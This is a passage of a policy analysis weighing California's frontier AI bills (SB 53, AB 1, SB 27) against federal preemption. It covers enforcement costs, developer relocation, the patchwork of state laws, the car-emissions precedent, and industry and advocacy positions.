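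If Congress did overcome these hurdles quickly, the federal government could gain the power to stop a model before California does. The July bill's emergency authority has no waiting period, so the Secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law. AB 1 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house of California's legislature voted to start it earlier. But the president can dismiss the Secretary, and the July bill does not require the Secretary to use the emergency authority. If federal law preempted state emergency powers, a developer could continue training a model that California officials considered dangerous but the Secretary did not.

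## Whether state rules can work in practice

California could still regulate AI development badly even if its rules survived every constitutional challenge. Developers might leave the state, or state inspectors might not understand what they see. Supporters of a national rule also argue that many states acting at once would create a complicated and expensive set of requirements, and that some dangers are beyond any state's control.

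### Relocation and the size of the market

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

Much of the training of AI models has already left California. Developers put their largest computing clusters where land and electricity are easier to get, such as Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee. California's advantage is its researchers, who are harder to move than chips. A company that ordered its staff to move to Austin would lose some of them to rivals that stayed.

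Whether a developer could avoid a California rule by leaving the state depends on the rule. Leaving would not avoid a duty to test every model offered to Californians, because that duty would apply wherever the developer was based. It could help a great deal against a cap on research computing like the one in SB 27, which is the strictest proposal but the easiest to escape by moving, because California has only a weak constitutional basis for controlling research in Texas.

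A developer that wanted to avoid rules tied to sales in a state would have to give up its customers there. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* points to California's large economy as well as its concentration of AI companies. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population and a quarter of the country's economic output. If a developer earned $10 billion a year in the United States, spread across the states in proportion to their output, leaving all three would cost it about $2.5 billion a year, far more than hiring an auditor.

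A large market is much more likely to keep companies in if its rules are cheap to follow. A company might give up a large state's market to avoid a rule that let competitors overtake it. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, which has more people than the United States, because it found the regulation there unpredictable.

### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI argues that states can create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. These laws would become the standard in practice, and Congress would eventually adopt it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism".

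The three enacted laws closely resemble each other and even use the same computing and revenue thresholds. CSIS says this is partly because the same companies, experts and advocacy groups advised on several of the laws. It also found that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance. For example, legislators added an independent audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

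A standard made this way will probably stay close to what the industry already accepts. In July, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and said they should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks. By September he had softened this position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and endorsed California's bills on independent safety assessors and AI auditors.

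Only one of the three laws, California's SB 53, is in force, so there is little evidence yet that they have changed how companies behave across the country. The published frameworks are weak evidence, because the major developers had them before SB 53 required them. A better test would compare the companies' safety practices before and after the law took effect. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. If that number rose after 2026, SB 53 might be part of the reason, though developers would also have had other reasons to test more, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

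Other state laws have clearly changed conduct nationwide. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a suit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs where anyone can read them.

The most relevant example is OpenAI's change of corporate structure in October 2025. Because a charity controlled the company, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Delaware's attorney general announced that the charity's safety committee would have authority to halt the release of a model, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state. Halting a release would affect users everywhere, but that decision belongs to a committee inside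 OpenAI, and the two states had this leverage only because the company, unusually, began as a nonprofit.

Companies can also limit a change to one state, as xAI did when it disabled nudification only for users in Minnesota. They cannot do this with training, because a change made for one state alters the model that everyone else gets, as Frazier points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a related complaint in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation."

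This is a serious complaint about democracy, but it assumes that state rules work. A critic who argues that California's rules would reshape every American model cannot easily also argue that developers could ignore those rules.

### Staff and money

California has assigned few people to its frontier AI law. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget included two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to set up and run the channels for incident reports and risk summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

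California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million. For an earlier version of the bill, the department estimated it would need attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus money for outside consultants. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the department said it could not take on the work without new funding. Such a staff can investigate a broken promise, but it can judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate only if the consultants can.

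The federal government has more resources, but fewer than one might expect. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the federal testing center, then called CAISI, had $11.0 million in fiscal 2026 and that the administration requested $28.0 million for 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counted part of a loan from another federal fund. The institute estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

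The federal center has about four times as much money as California's two offices would have for SB 53. Both sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a single AI training run can cost. The comparison also makes the center look stronger than it is, because the center has no power to enforce anything.

### What AB 1 and SB 27 would cost to run

If California enacted AB 1 and SB 27, it would need a new kind of staff. Nobody has published an official estimate of what that staff would cost, but the Institute for Progress's figures for the federal center can be used to make a rough one. The institute assumes $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits and overhead, and one support employee for every six to ten technical employees.

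If AB 1 covered eight large developers and the state assigned four evaluators to each, it would need 32 evaluators. The one-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents would require someone competent to be on duty at all times, which takes about five people. Another ten could set SB 27's computing limits and check the developers' monthly reports. In total, the state would need 47 technical employees, plus about eight other staff.

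| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 55 employees at $350,000 | $19.3 million |
| Other overhead, at 10% | $1.9 million |
| Outside contractors | $2.1 million |
| Computing for tests | $1.7 million |
| Total | $25.0 million |

This is about nine times what the state proposed to spend on SB 53, but less than 1% of the Office of Emergency Services' $3 billion budget. California could also charge large developers for the cost, as New York does for its new office. Eight developers would pay about $3 million each.

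Hiring is a bigger obstacle than funding, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more at the companies that build them. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate and warns that senior researchers would cost more. California could fill some of the gap with the independent organizations that SB 813 will designate, as long as they do not also depend on the developers for work.

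The office's record with complicated technology is another reason to think it would have trouble deciding each quarter how five AI labs may use their chips. It struggled to coordinate four telephone vendors on a new digital system for 911 calls, which it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $457 million since 2019, mostly on monthly operating costs, and now plans to finish in 2030. It paused the project in late 2024 after dispatch centers reported lost and misrouted calls. The budget committee's staff found that the office's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems.

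The office is better suited to AB 1's emergency work because it routinely receives urgent reports and coordinates responses. Legislators could put the computing limits under a specialist agency and give the office the power to issue emergency orders.

States also need money to bring lawsuits. California pays for many consumer-protection cases from a fund that collects penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws Bonta is using against OpenAI. After the state lent $280 million from the fund to its general budget, the fund's balance was projected to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. A large penalty could refill the fund, but the state would first have to pay for the case and win it.

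Most states could not afford all this, but most would not need to, because a well-staffed office in California would also protect people in Nebraska if it made a developer fix a model before release. States can also share enforcement. They have long formed coalitions to split the cost of suing large companies, and one coalition subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

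### Classified information

The federal government's clearest advantage over the states is its access to classified information. Judging whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowledge that federal law keeps from most people. The Institute for Progress expects that even CAISI, the federal center for AI testing, will need the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security for tests of this kind.

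California has some access to federal intelligence through the State Threat Assessment System, which its emergency office oversees. The California Department of Finance describes the system as sharing intelligence among local, state, federal and tribal agencies and private companies. But federal agencies decide what they share, and an administration that opposed California's rules could share less.

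States' lack of access to classified information matters more for some dangers than for others. A state cannot easily test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, and should rely on federal test results where it can get them. But it can find out without classified information whether a developer monitored its AI agents during a test, kept them off the internet, or used a model internally before finishing the evaluations it had promised.

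Access to secrets does not guarantee that the federal government is prepared, either. The Institute for Progress found that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the company released it to selected partners.

### How much the laws conflict

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and cited 1,000 pending state bills. Thierer used a similar figure. Both figures include proposals on every AI topic, from school policies to deepfakes, and most bills never pass. As of December 2026, a frontier developer faces three enacted state laws on catastrophic risk.

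Those laws differ, but a company can obey all three at once because none forbids what another requires. It can report every covered incident within 72 hours, or sooner where a law requires it, write one framework detailed enough for New York's law, and hire the auditor Illinois requires. The extra cost comes mainly from registering in two states and sending similar documents to three agencies, which is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

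Governors have also worked to keep the laws compatible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected when she signed New York's RAISE Act that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she negotiated amendments that aligned it with California's law.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. New York's new office can write its own regulations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of the amended act's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's law. AB 1 would lower California's computing threshold to a tenth of the level the other two states use. A pending Michigan bill would instead use spending thresholds, covering models that cost more than $5 million in computing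 if the developer had spent more than $100 million on such models in a year.

Stricter rules would also be harder to combine across states than disclosure rules. If California and New York defined "research computing" differently, a developer would have to keep two sets of records for the same chips. If ten states each placed evaluators inside a lab, dozens more people would have access to its most valuable secrets, which would increase the risk of theft. Lehane gives security as one reason to prefer federal rules for outside assessors.

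States could avoid most of the patchwork problem by accepting each other's evaluators and definitions. Illinois law already does something similar by letting developers comply through a designated federal standard. But states don't have to cooperate, and Congress could solve the problem with one statute. The patchwork is a good reason to want a federal law eventually, though it does not show that the current state laws are unworkable.

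### Matters that no state controls

Some of the most powerful ways to influence AI development, such as licensing exports of advanced chips, are available only to the federal government. California could limit how a company in San Francisco uses its chips, but it could not stop a manufacturer from selling the same chips to a laboratory in Abu Dhabi.

States also cannot make treaties, and the Constitution restricts their other agreements with foreign governments. Some cooperation is possible, and in 2020 a federal judge upheld California's agreement to link its carbon permit market with Quebec's. But no state could negotiate with China to limit AI training runs or arrange for inspectors to verify the limit.

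A state also cannot decide how the military uses AI. If the Pentagon relied on a model that California had ordered its developer to suspend, the federal government would argue that the state was interfering with national defense, and that argument would have a good chance of succeeding.

These limits are most serious for SB 27. A test can make one model safer whatever happens abroad, but the benefit of slowing five American labs shrinks if foreign labs catch up and take the same risks. Anyone who wants to slow AI development worldwide will eventually need the federal government. Lehane, who favors international standards on when to slow or stop, argues that the United States must first establish credible rules at home. State laws could be the first version of those rules.

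### How California's car rules became federal law

Supporters of state action argue that states can test rules on a smaller scale and let Congress copy what works. In the best-known precedent, California adopted the country's first limits on exhaust from new cars in 1966. The first federal limits, for cars of the 1968 model year, largely followed California's. Carmakers had resisted federal regulation but came to prefer it once other states began to consider their own rules.

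In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, much as AI companies now want it to bar state AI rules. But it let California keep setting stricter standards if the federal government granted a waiver. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards, but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and California can still experiment with stricter ones.

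California's position on AI today resembles its position on cars before 1967, when it needed no federal permission to regulate their emissions. Since then, its special authority to set its own emissions rules for new cars has rested entirely on a federal statute, and Congress can withdraw it. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking three of the waivers that let California enforce such rules, including the one for its plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and California sued.

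A similar arrangement for AI would let California be stricter than the federal government while limiting the number of different rules. It would also give California more influence than it has over cars, because frontier developers, unlike carmakers, cannot build a separate version for Texas.

A state can influence federal rules without a special exemption, as New York has done. Its Department of Financial Services, which will oversee frontier developers in the state, issued cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017. The Federal Trade Commission drew heavily on them when it rewrote its own data-security rule in 2021.

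The same thing has begun to happen with AI. According to CSIS, the Great American AI Act is built around the measures state laws already established, and it borrows a model for independent verification from Virginia and Connecticut. But states have mostly tested disclosure rules. Congress can learn from them how to write an incident-reporting rule, though no state has yet tried limiting research computing or ordering a developer to suspend training.

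### Who wants which regulator

OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and supports state laws until Congress acts. In August 2026 it said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposed federal law would build on the three state laws and then override state rules on frontier safety (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Meanwhile its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that seeks to override state AI laws, a contrast Stan (2026) describes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Brockman's donations are personal, but they make the company's support for state action less convincing.

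Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was still a bill. It said then that it would prefer a federal standard, but that AI would keep advancing before Congress agreed on one. That argument gets stronger each year that Congress does not set a standard.

Google asked the White House in 2025 for a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI development. Meta created political groups that year to back state candidates who favor lighter AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes state rules on how companies build models, is another major donor to the super PAC that Brockman supports. Smaller companies and their investors have more reason than Google to fear separate paperwork for fifty states, although the current frontier laws exempt nearly all smaller companies from the heavier duties.

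Trade associations mostly opposed SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents in September 2025, while the state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress in May 2025 to drop its proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Newsweek that "continued leadership in adopting state-level protections is critical". Attorneys general would lose power under such a ban, so their opposition is unsurprising, but they also handle complaints when a product hurts someone.

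Policy researchers who accept state laws do not all want stricter ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A state agency can in principle revise its rules faster than Congress can amend a statute, but only if the state legislature gives it the power and staff to do so.

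Safety groups have pursued laws where they expect to pass them soonest. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53 and now sponsor two more bills there, AB 1 and SB 27. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, said that California "seems ready to act in months". Mowshowitz has followed the same reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI's bargain, in which states would give up their frontier rules in return for a good federal law, could be the right deal if the details were good. By December he had stopped waiting for such a law and endorsed AB 1 and SB 27.
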